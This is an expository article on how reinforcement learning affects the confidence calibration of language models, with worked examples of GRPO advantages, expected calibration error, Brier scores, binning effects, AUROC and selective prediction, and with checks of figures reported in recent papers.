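# Calibration of language models after reinforcement learning: how overconfidence arises and how it is measured

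## Language model confidence and reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token. Researchers use these probabilities, among other signals, to estimate the model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that is read as the model's probability that its answer is correct. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. It is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. Developers use it to make models better at mathematics and code. Some research groups have found that it also raises the probability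 that models assign to their wrong answers.

A model can assign high probability to every token of a wrong answer. In an invented example, someone asks a model how many divisors 360 has. The model writes 360 = 2² × 3² × 5, adds one to each exponent, multiplies the results and answers 18. The factorisation should have 2³ in it, which gives the correct answer of 24. Every token in the reply, including the wrong exponent, has a probability of at least 0.97, so the token probabilities would not alert a reader to the error.

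### Token probabilities and entropy

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, write this as

p(w) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

In the divisor example, the probability of "18" is conditional on the model having already written 2² × 3² × 5. This is the factorisation of 180, which has 18 divisors. The model can therefore give its final answer a probability near 1 even if it made a mistake several lines earlier.

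Products of many probabilities become tiny, so in practice people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with probability 1 has log probability 0, and less probable tokens have negative values. Long answers still score low. For example, if an answer has 1,000 tokens whose probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.98, their product is about 2 in a billion. If this product were used as the measure of confidence, nearly every long solution would get very low confidence, whether it was right or wrong. The usual fix is to use the mean log probability, which is the sum of the log probabilities divided by the number of tokens. In this example it is about −0.020, and exponentiating it gives 0.98 per token.

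Averaging token probabilities can also hide a single token that contains a mistake. Suppose 999 tokens have probability 0.99 and the token with the mistake has probability 0.01. The geometric mean is 0.985, compared with 0.990 if all 1,000 tokens had probability 0.99, and a reader would be unlikely to notice so small a difference.

Papers may report confidence as the probability of a whole answer or as a per-token average, and it is worth checking which. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) define confidence as the raw product of all token probabilities. They report that its average rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 while they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. A 1,000-token answer would need a geometric mean token probability of 0.99998 to reach a product of 0.98, and their training setup allowed answers of up to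 3,000 tokens. The reported values look much more like some per-token average, so it is safer to treat them as evidence that confidence rose than as probabilities of whole answers.

Entropy describes something slightly different: how widely the model spreads probability over all the tokens it could write next. At a single position it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens has entropy 0.69, and a split of 0.98 to 0.02 has entropy of about 0.10. Log probability concerns only the token that the model actually wrote, whereas entropy takes in the alternatives as well. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tracked its average during training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. It began at about 0.37.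 It ended at 0.118 when they updated the model once per batch of questions, and at 0.018 when they updated it four times per batch. Low entropy means sharp probabilities, and sharp probabilities can sit on the wrong token as easily as on the right one.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Token probabilities require the least extra computation of any source of confidence estimates, since the model already computes them as it writes. However, developers of closed models often withhold them, and outsiders then have to approximate them by drawing many samples. Token probabilities also measure how likely the model is to produce a particular string, while a user wants to know how likely the answer is to be correct. In an example from Wagner and Abend, a model predicting a coin toss may put some of its probability on "heads" and some on "the coin landed on heads", so each string has a lower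 probability than the event that both describe. One can add up the probabilities of all strings that mean the same thing, but it is not obvious how to classify "probably heads". A worked mathematical solution has far more possible wordings than a coin toss, and its mean log probability includes every "therefore" and "we get" along with the steps that decide the answer.

Verbalized confidence is a confidence that the model states in its output, such as "80%". It takes a few extra tokens and works with any model. Wagner and Abend prefer it on theoretical grounds, because a stated probability refers directly to the event and does not depend on how the answer is phrased. But it measures what the model has learned to write when asked for a number, which is not guaranteed to track accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was higher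 for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one about 61% of the time, averaged over their mathematics benchmarks. The figure for token probabilities was about 80%. Average accuracy was also lower when the prompt asked for a confidence (46.4% against 49.0%). This difference may be noise, since some of the benchmarks are small, but it is a reason not to assume that asking for a confidence leaves accuracy unchanged. Models therefore seem to need training before their stated confidence is reliable. Wagner and Abend would probably agree, since they don't claim that current models report good numbers unaided.

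The remaining option is to sample several answers to the same question and see how many agree. If 48 of 64 samples end in "24", the confidence in 24 is 0.75. This method doesn't require token probabilities, and differences in wording don't matter as long as a program can extract and compare the final answers. It does require generating 64 answers instead of one, but the extra samples can also improve accuracy. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, taking the most common answer among 64 samples raised accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 51.7% to 60.9%. Using fewer samples takes less computation but makes the confidence estimate noisier. If the true rate of agreement is one half, the standard error is about 0.18 with 8 samples and 0.06 with 64.

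Agreement measures how concentrated the model's final answers are. A model that makes the same factorisation mistake every time will answer 18 in all 64 samples and receive a confidence of 1. Agreement depends only on the final answer, so a careful solution and a lucky one that both end in 24 receive the same confidence, though their mean log probabilities may differ.

### Two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came first. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions by having it imitate examples. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model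 to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT inherited, on roughly 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts in the last step.

Each answer gets one score for the whole text. The algorithm maximises

expected reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had at the start, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. The penalty exists because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human preferences, and a language model optimised too hard against it drifts towards text that scores well and is not in fact better.

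Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a checker. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe. The checker, a program, extracts the final answer from the model's text, compares it with the known solution, and returns a fixed reward if they match (10 in Tulu 3, 1 in most later work) and 0 if they do not. Tulu 3's RLVR training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them math problems and half instructions that a program could check, such as constraints on the form of a reply. After this stage, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 87.6% of GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, up from 84.3%.

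Many released models have been trained with both reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses automatic checkers, and reinforcement learning with reward models. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, went through a long stretch of RLVR, then imitation training on about 800,000 samples, then further reinforcement learning that mixed checkers with reward models. Measurements of such a model's confidence reflect the combined effect of all these stages, so it is hard to attribute a change to any one of them.

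### The GRPO advantage

Reinforcement learning algorithms compare each reward with a baseline, because a correct answer is more informative when the question is hard. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it determines how far training raises or lowers that answer's probability. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind *Tulu 3*, gets its baseline from an additional model, usually about as large as the language model itself, that learns to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does not need this additional model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. GRPO originally took its scores from a reward model, but it has since become a standard choice for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

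For answer i in a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 2 answers in a group of 8 are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which sum to 1.5 across the group. The variance is therefore 1.5/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is 0.433. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one. The advantages in the group add up to zero.

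*OR Else* (2026) points out that these values depend on how one computes the group's standard deviation. Ma and colleagues divide by the group size, 8, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by 7 instead, as statisticians often do for samples, gives a standard deviation of 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

With 0-or-1 rewards, the formula simplifies to √((1−p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one, where p is the share of the group that is correct. Rare outcomes therefore have the strongest effect. In a group of 8, a single correct answer has advantage +2.65, which strongly raises its probability, and a single wrong answer has advantage −2.65, which lowers its probability equally strongly. When all 8 answers are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of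 the update.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the reply about 360 belonged to the group in the worked example, the wrong exponent and the correct statement of the divisor rule after it would both get an advantage of −0.58. Jin and colleagues derive that, at each position, a positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers the probabilities of the other tokens, while a negative advantage does the opposite. GRPO also clips the update. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio in the direction its advantage favours (20% is a common limit), the token contributes no further gradient from that batch.

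### Accuracy and calibration

This calculation does not use the model's confidence. If two wrong answers in the worked group had mean token probabilities of 0.98 and 0.60, both would still have reward 0 and advantage −0.58. Adding "I am only 30% sure" to an answer would not change these values, because the checker scores only the final answer. The KL penalty might limit a general rise in confidence, because it discourages movement away from the starting probabilities, but Ma and colleagues set it to zero in their training runs and Jin and colleagues removed it from theirs.

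Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show the effect of rewarding single outputs rather than the distribution they come from. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that always predicts heads is right 70% of the time, while a model that predicts heads with probability 0.7, matching the coin, is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A reward for correct predictions therefore favours the model that puts probability 1 on heads, and anyone who reads that 1 as the chance of heads will mistake a 70% chance for a certainty. The same model could still state "70%" if asked for the odds, so Wagner and Abend want probabilities in the text of the answer.

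Accuracy can improve without calibration improving, and a model can be well calibrated but inaccurate. For example, a model that solves 40% of its problems and has confidence 0.4 in each answer is perfectly calibrated. A reward for correctness does not necessarily make calibration worse. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the mean log probability of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them, which makes the two harder to tell apart. But accuracy also rises during training. Suppose a model starts with average confidence 0.90 and accuracy 50%, and ends with 0.98 and 70%. Whether its calibration improved depends on the measure, because the difference between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.40 to 0.28, while its confidence in wrong answers may have risen.

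## Expected calibration error and confidence–accuracy curves

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence c that it produces,

P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied this definition to networks that classify images and documents, and recent papers on language models still cite them for it. A finite test cannot show exactly whether a network meets the definition, because a confidence such as 0.9137 may occur only once, and that one answer is either right or wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped answers with similar confidence into bins and compared each bin's accuracy with its average confidence.

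A confidence–accuracy curve, which many papers call a reliability diagram, plots accuracy against confidence for each bin of answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. The model is overconfident where the curve lies below the diagonal and underconfident where it lies above. For example, a point at confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.3 means that only 30% of the answers given with 90% confidence were correct. If the curve lies below the diagonal but rises steadily, the model's confidence is too high, but its more confident answers are still more likely to be correct. If the curve is flat, confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

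Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into a single number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of 0.2 means that confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 20 percentage points across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

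Guo and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins of equal width. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, ECE was 4.9% for LeNet, a 5-layer network designed in the 1990s, and 16.5% for a much more accurate 110-layer network. They also found that during one stretch of training, a 110-layer network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log-likelihood score on the same test images got worse. So accuracy could improve while calibration worsened even in ordinary supervised training, without reinforcement learning.

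### Three models on 100 questions

The following three invented models each answer 100 questions. Models A and B give the same answers, but B is much more confident in them. Model C gets ten more questions right than either.

| Model | Answers at each confidence | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 at 0.80 (32 correct), 60 at 0.30 (18 correct) | 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.190 |
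| B | 40 at 0.99 (32 correct), 60 at 0.90 (18 correct) | 50% | 0.936 | 0.436 | 0.420 |
| C | 80 at 0.98 (52 correct), 20 at 0.90 (8 correct) | 60% | 0.964 | 0.364 | 0.367 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since 32/40 is 0.80 and 18/60 is 0.30. Model B has accuracy 0.80 and confidence 0.99 in the first group, a gap of 0.19, and accuracy 0.30 and confidence 0.90 in the second, a gap of 0.60. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the total gives an expected calibration error of 0.4 × 0.19 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.436. The same calculation for model C gives 0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.364.

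ECE is easy to misjudge from the curve alone, because the plot shows the size of each gap but not how many answers are in each group. Model B's two gaps have an unweighted average of 0.395 and model C's have 0.415, so someone comparing the curves by eye might think C is worse calibrated. But B has the higher ECE, because most of its answers are in the group with the larger gap. Guo and colleagues drew histograms of confidence above their diagrams, but most later papers dropped them, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

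*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a more informative plot to study language models' confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. The plot replaces the bins with a smoothed curve whose width varies with the number of answers nearby. Two histograms underneath show the confidence of correct and incorrect answers separately. A cross marks mean confidence and mean accuracy, which for model B would be at (0.936, 0.50), far below the diagonal. The smoothing can distort the curve when confidence is very high. The plots average over a fixed bandwidth of 0.05, and model B's two groups are only 0.09 apart, so smoothing would bring their accuracies on the curve closer together.

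### The Brier score

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the model's confidence is c. The expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

A lower score is better. The first term is zero only when c = p, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. The second term doesn't depend on c. It is zero when the answer is certain to be right or wrong, and largest when p is one half.

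The same split works for a whole test. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) describe the Brier score as squared calibration error plus a second term, which they call sharpness. (Elsewhere, "sharp" means that probabilities are close to 0 or 1.) The second term is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the groups of answers that share a confidence. It is small when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

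The two terms are 0 and 0.190 for model A, and 0.230 and 0.190 for model B. The second term is the same because A and B sort the answers into the same two groups, so they differ only in the confidence they attach to each group. In principle, someone could repair B by relabelling 0.99 as 0.80 and 0.90 as 0.30. Model C, whose terms are 0.137 and 0.230, is harder to repair because its confidence does little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model with 60% accuracy would get 0.240 on the second term by giving every answer the same confidence. C also has a lower AUROC (the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one) than A and B.

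ECE does not measure this kind of loss. A model that reported its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0, just like model A. If its accuracy were 50%, its Brier score would be 0.25, worse than model A's 0.190.

The Brier score, however, mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time but always has confidence 0.99 is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.09. Its Brier score is 0.098, about half that of the perfectly calibrated model A, mostly because it gets more questions right. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting calibration and sharpness together, and reports that plots of calibration alone made it hard to compare two methods of correcting confidence. For language models, the simplest way to follow this advice is to report accuracy, ECE and the Brier score together.

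### When ECE falls because accuracy rises

Suppose training turns model B into model C and lowers ECE from 0.436 to 0.364. Calibration has improved by this measure, but mean confidence has risen from 0.936 to 0.964, and mean confidence in wrong answers has risen from 0.914 to 0.956. A user who receives a wrong answer therefore gets less warning from C than from B.

If every bin is overconfident, all the gaps have the same sign and ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. Between B and C, accuracy rises by 10 points and mean confidence by 2.8, so ECE falls by 7.2 points. If a model's confidence is near 1 on every answer, its ECE falls whenever its accuracy improves, because its confidence can barely rise.

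Ma and colleagues noticed this problem, so they also report positive calibration error (PCE), which uses the same formula as ECE but adds up only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This helps when a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, because PCE leaves out the underconfidence. It does not fix the problem they introduced it for, because when all the bins are overconfident, as in models B and C, PCE equals ECE and falls with it. The average confidence in wrong answers would be a better choice here, since it has no such direct link to accuracy.

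### The choice of bins

ECE can miss miscalibration within a bin because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 100 answers. Fifty have confidence 0.91 and are all correct, and the other fifty have confidence 0.99, of which 45 are correct. The bin's average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to ECE. Yet the first group is underconfident by 0.09 and the second is overconfident by 0.09, and the group with higher confidence is less accurate.

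Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, list this cancellation among the faults of ECE. They add that neural networks' confidence tends to cluster near 1, so with 10 to 20 bins of equal width, one or two bins usually determine most of the result. If a model's average confidence were around 0.98, nearly all its answers would fall into the last bin, and ECE would be close to the absolute difference between its average confidence and its accuracy.

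Kumar and colleagues proved that, leaving sampling noise aside, averaging within bins can make calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger. They also showed that for any set of bins, one can construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They found a milder underestimate in practice when they tested VGG16, an image classifier, on 25,000 pictures after adjusting its confidence with a standard correction method. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. These figures are for a root-mean-square version of calibration error, but they reported the same pattern for ECE.

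Small changes in the bins can also substantially change the curve or the ECE. In *Calibrate* (2022), going from 8 bins to 10 visibly changed the curve of a classifier trained on breast cancer data. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, give an extreme example with two equally common cases. The model is always wrong in the first, with confidence just under 0.5, and always right in the second, with confidence just over 0.5. An odd number of equal-width bins puts both cases in the middle bin, giving a binned ECE of 0, while an even number separates them at 0.5, giving a binned ECE of about 0.5.

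Researchers have proposed several fixes. Nixon and colleagues set the bin boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of answers, which makes the bins narrower where confidence scores cluster. They tried 10 to 50 bins and found that rankings of correction methods were much more stable with these adaptive bins than with equal-width bins. Overconfidence and underconfidence within an adaptive bin can still cancel out, though. More errors cancel when there are few bins, but with many bins, each bin's accuracy is estimated from only a few answers.

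Błasiok and colleagues instead measure a model's distance from calibration as the smallest average change in its confidence that would make it perfectly calibrated. In their two-case example the distance is tiny, because moving both confidences to exactly 0.5 is enough, while the unbinned ECE is about 0.5. This measure is probably closer to what most people mean by "nearly calibrated". However, a list of confidences and outcomes isn't enough to compute the distance exactly, since it also depends on which inputs received which confidence. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) cites a result for a related measure, the upper distance. To tell a large upper distance from a much smaller one, a test needs a number of samples that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs. A language model accepts almost any text, so the test would need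 far too many samples to be feasible.

One can compute only an approximation of the distance. Błasiok and colleagues recommend either a measure based on the Laplace kernel, which compares answers according to how close their confidences are, or one based on bins of random width and position. For anyone who wants to keep ordinary bins, they suggest shifting all the boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the distance. This bound is conservative, since with ten bins it adds 0.1, so even model A would score at least 0.1.

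The choice of bins matters much less for a model that is overconfident at every level of confidence. For such a model, binned ECE, unbinned ECE and Błasiok and colleagues' distance from calibration all equal mean confidence minus accuracy. Model B, for example, has an ECE of 0.436 whether its answers go into one bin or two. The choice of bins matters most when a model is close to calibrated or when its curve crosses the diagonal.

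### Two checks for published figures

Two inequalities allow a reader to check reported calibration errors without access to the data. The first is that ECE is never below the difference between mean confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b| ≥ |Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)| = |accuracy − mean confidence|

However the predictions are binned, expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the absolute difference between mean confidence and mean accuracy. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins, while the difference between the means lets positive and negative gaps cancel. On a plot of accuracy against confidence with a cross at the two means, the vertical distance from the cross to the diagonal is therefore the lowest value ECE can have.

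The second check is that PCE never exceeds ECE if both use the same confidences and bins, because PCE sums only some of ECE's terms, which are all nonnegative.

Several figures from Ma and colleagues fail these checks. Using token probabilities as confidence, they report a PCE of 0.505 and an ECE of 0.370 for their GRPO-trained model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model's PCE is also above its ECE on their other four mathematics benchmarks. They may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins, although the paper's formula divides by the total. That would make PCE the average gap among overconfident answers, which can exceed ECE.

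The paper's figures also fail the first check, that ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The paper gives mean confidence above 0.98 after training and accuracy of 42.5% on AIME 2024, so ECE should be at least 0.555. The confidence figure may be an average over all five benchmarks, since the PCE values plotted beside it match the five-benchmark averages. But average accuracy was 60.4%, so average ECE should still be at least 0.376, and the paper reports 0.248. The plot and the table may use different definitions of confidence. It seems unwise to rely on the size of the calibration errors until someone recomputes these figures from the raw answers.

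### Small test sets

Many mathematics benchmarks are small, so their calibration figures are noisy. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 40% accuracy on 30 questions, this is √(0.24/30) ≈ 0.089, or about 9 percentage points. If a model has confidence close to 0.98 in every answer, ECE is roughly 0.98 minus accuracy, so it has about the same standard error. A 5-point change in ECE between two versions of the model could easily be due to chance.

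Evaluators often sample several answers to each question to reduce noise. Ma and colleagues repeated their evaluations on small benchmarks four times, which gives 120 answers for the 30 AIME problems. If the answers were independent, the standard error would fall from 9 points to 4.5. But a model that solves a problem once will often solve it again. If it always gave the same result on the same problem, the repeats would add no information and the standard error would stay at 9 points. If half of the variance came from differences between problems and half from differences between samples, the standard error would be about 7 points. These figures describe the uncertainty in estimating the model's accuracy on problems of this kind in general. The uncertainty is smaller if the goal is to measure accuracy on these 30 problems alone, or to compare two models on the same problems.

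Noise also raises ECE, because ECE counts every chance gap between confidence and accuracy as an error, whether the gap is positive or negative. If model A answered 100 new questions with the same true probabilities, its ECE would be about 0.05 on average, even though its true calibration error is 0. On 30 questions it would be about 0.09. Using more bins makes this worse, since fewer answers fall into each. Binning can also lower ECE by hiding real errors, but in a small test this doesn't necessarily cancel out the increase from noise.

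Kumar and colleagues studied a correction that meteorologists introduced for estimates of squared calibration error. It subtracts acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1), an estimate of the squared gap that chance alone would produce, from each bin's squared gap. They proved that the number of samples needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one. In their experiments on images, the corrected estimate was also closer to the true value, especially with many bins or few samples. The correction does not account for errors that cancel within a bin.

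Even 1,000 questions may not be enough to detect a small change in ECE. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in its prompts, and measured ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, using 11 bins with equal numbers of answers. ECE was 0.097 before training (95% interval 0.075 to 0.126) and 0.103 afterwards (0.082 to 0.135). Sahoo reports that the difference is not statistically significant (permutation test, p = 0.38), so the title overstates the result. Judging by the widths of these intervals, establishing a difference of 0.006 between two independent tests would take nearly 40,000 questions. Comparing the models question by question would take fewer, because both answered the same set.

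## Separating right from wrong answers, and selective prediction

A consistently overconfident model can still be useful if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. To check this, an evaluator samples answers to a set of questions, grades them, computes each answer's mean log probability, and plots separate histograms for right and wrong answers. The log-probability gap is the difference between the averages of the two groups, but the overlap of the histograms matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer.

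In *Distributional Clarity*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) plotted the geometric mean of the token probabilities for right and wrong answers on AIME 2024, using three models trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Right and wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B formed two fairly compact, clearly separated groups. For Llama-3.1-8B and OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with extra training on reasoning text, the groups overlapped heavily, and wrong answers were often as probable as right ones.

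How well log probability separates right from wrong answers depends on the spread of each group as well as the gap between their averages. Suppose that right answers have an average log probability of −0.20 and wrong ones −0.24, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04. A random right answer then has a higher log probability than a random wrong one about 76% of the time. Suppose training then raises the averages to −0.05 and −0.06, which cuts the gap to a quarter of its size. If the standard deviation also shrinks to 0.01, the figure is still 76%, but if it shrinks only to 0.02, the figure falls to 64%. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO narrowed the gap, which suggests that right and wrong answers became harder to tell apart, but we would also need the spreads to be sure.

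Sun and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette coefficient from cluster analysis. For each answer to a question, a is the average difference between its probability and those of other answers of the same kind (right or wrong), and b is the average difference between its probability and those of answers of the other kind. The answer's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and S is the average score over all answers to the question. S is close to 1 when the right and wrong answers form two compact groups that are far apart. It is equally high when the wrong answers have the higher probabilities, so when Sun and colleagues use S to weight training questions, they make it negative in that case.

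They also found that Qwen solved questions with positive S 52.3% of the time and questions with negative S only 6.5% of the time. Part of this difference may come from how S works. Suppose every right answer to a question has probability 0.90 and the wrong ones are evenly spread between 0.80 and 1.00. Probability then doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, yet S is about 0.35 if half the answers are right and about −0.18 if a tenth are.

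### AUROC

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, measures the overlap directly. A tie counts as half. Model A from the previous section has 50 right answers, 32 at confidence 0.80 and 18 at 0.30, and 50 wrong ones, 8 at 0.80 and 42 at 0.30. These make 2,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 32 × 42 = 1,344 of them, and the two tie in 32 × 8 + 18 × 42 = 1,012, so

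AUROC = (1,344 + 1,012/2) / 2,500 = 0.74

Model B also has an AUROC of 0.74, because its confidences of 0.99 and 0.90 put the same answers in the same order. Model C's AUROC is 0.583, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

AUROC depends only on how scores rank the answers, so it works for scores that aren't probabilities of being correct. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) use perplexity, the exponential of the negative mean log probability, where a lower value means more confidence. They chose AUROC over expected calibration error (ECE) partly because perplexity isn't comparable with a chance of being correct. The same objection applies to average token probabilities. Solutions whose tokens have an average probability of 0.98 need not be right 98% of the time, so an ECE based on that average partly reflects the choice of scale.

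### One question or many

A high AUROC over a whole benchmark may only mean that the model's confidence is higher on easy questions. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time, and its confidence in every answer to them is 0.95. It answers hard questions correctly 5% of the time, and its confidence in every answer to them is 0.05. The model is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of each type, its AUROC pooled over all questions is 0.95. But for any single question the AUROC is 0.5, because the right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

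Pooled AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. If the success rates and confidences in this example were 0.70 and 0.30, calibration would still be perfect, but the pooled AUROC would be 0.70. A fall in pooled AUROC from one benchmark to another may therefore mean only that the second benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty.

Someone who gets one answer to each of many questions and wants to know which to check needs a good pooled AUROC, but a system that samples several answers to one question and picks the best needs confidence to differ between those answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues built such a system, which weights each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it. They tested four sources of confidence on nine models and four benchmarks. Before computing ECE, they rescaled each source with a temperature, a single number fitted to the data.

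| Source of confidence | ECE after rescaling | Within-question score | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Mean token probability of the answer | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of "1" when asked to rate the answer 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column compares the 10 samples used in the weighted vote with the number an ordinary majority vote needed for the same accuracy. The source with the lowest ECE saved the fewest samples, while ranking the sources by within-question score gave the same order as ranking them by samples saved. There are only four sources, and two of them saved almost the same amount, but the result fits the easy-and-hard example well.

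The within-question score pairs right and wrong answers to the same question and measures how often the right one has higher confidence. Taubenfeld and colleagues' formula counts a tie as zero, which would give the easy-and-hard example a score of 0 instead of 0.5. They probably counted ties as half in practice, because a confidence source that can only be 0 or 1 produces many ties and would be unlikely to reach 52.2% if they counted as zero. Wang and colleagues compute AUROC for each question and average over questions. Their printed formula includes pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, which can never count as successes. Including these pairs would keep the result near or below 0.5, so the published values of up to 0.79 must come only from pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

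These two averages weight questions differently. With 30 samples per question, a question with 15 right answers contributes 225 pairs to the pooled count of Taubenfeld and colleagues, while one with a single right answer contributes 29. The average of Wang and colleagues weights both questions equally. Both methods exclude questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, which complicates comparisons before and after training. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that 16 samples will contain no right answer and the question will be excluded. If training raises the success rate to 30%, the question will almost always be included. A change in within-question AUROC may thus come partly from a change in which questions it covers, so it would be better to compare the two models on the questions for which each gave both right and wrong answers.

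### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the idea to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers given / questions answered

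Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. The risk–coverage curve shows selective risk at every level of coverage. Some papers instead plot precision, the share of answered questions that the model gets right, against coverage, which gives the same curve upside down.

Here are the error rates among answered questions for the three invented models. Where several answers have the same confidence and only some fit within the coverage, the error rates are based on a random choice among them.

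| Coverage | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 35% |
| 40% | 20% | 35% |
| 60% | 37% | 35% |
| 80% | 45% | 35% |
| 100% | 50% | 40% |

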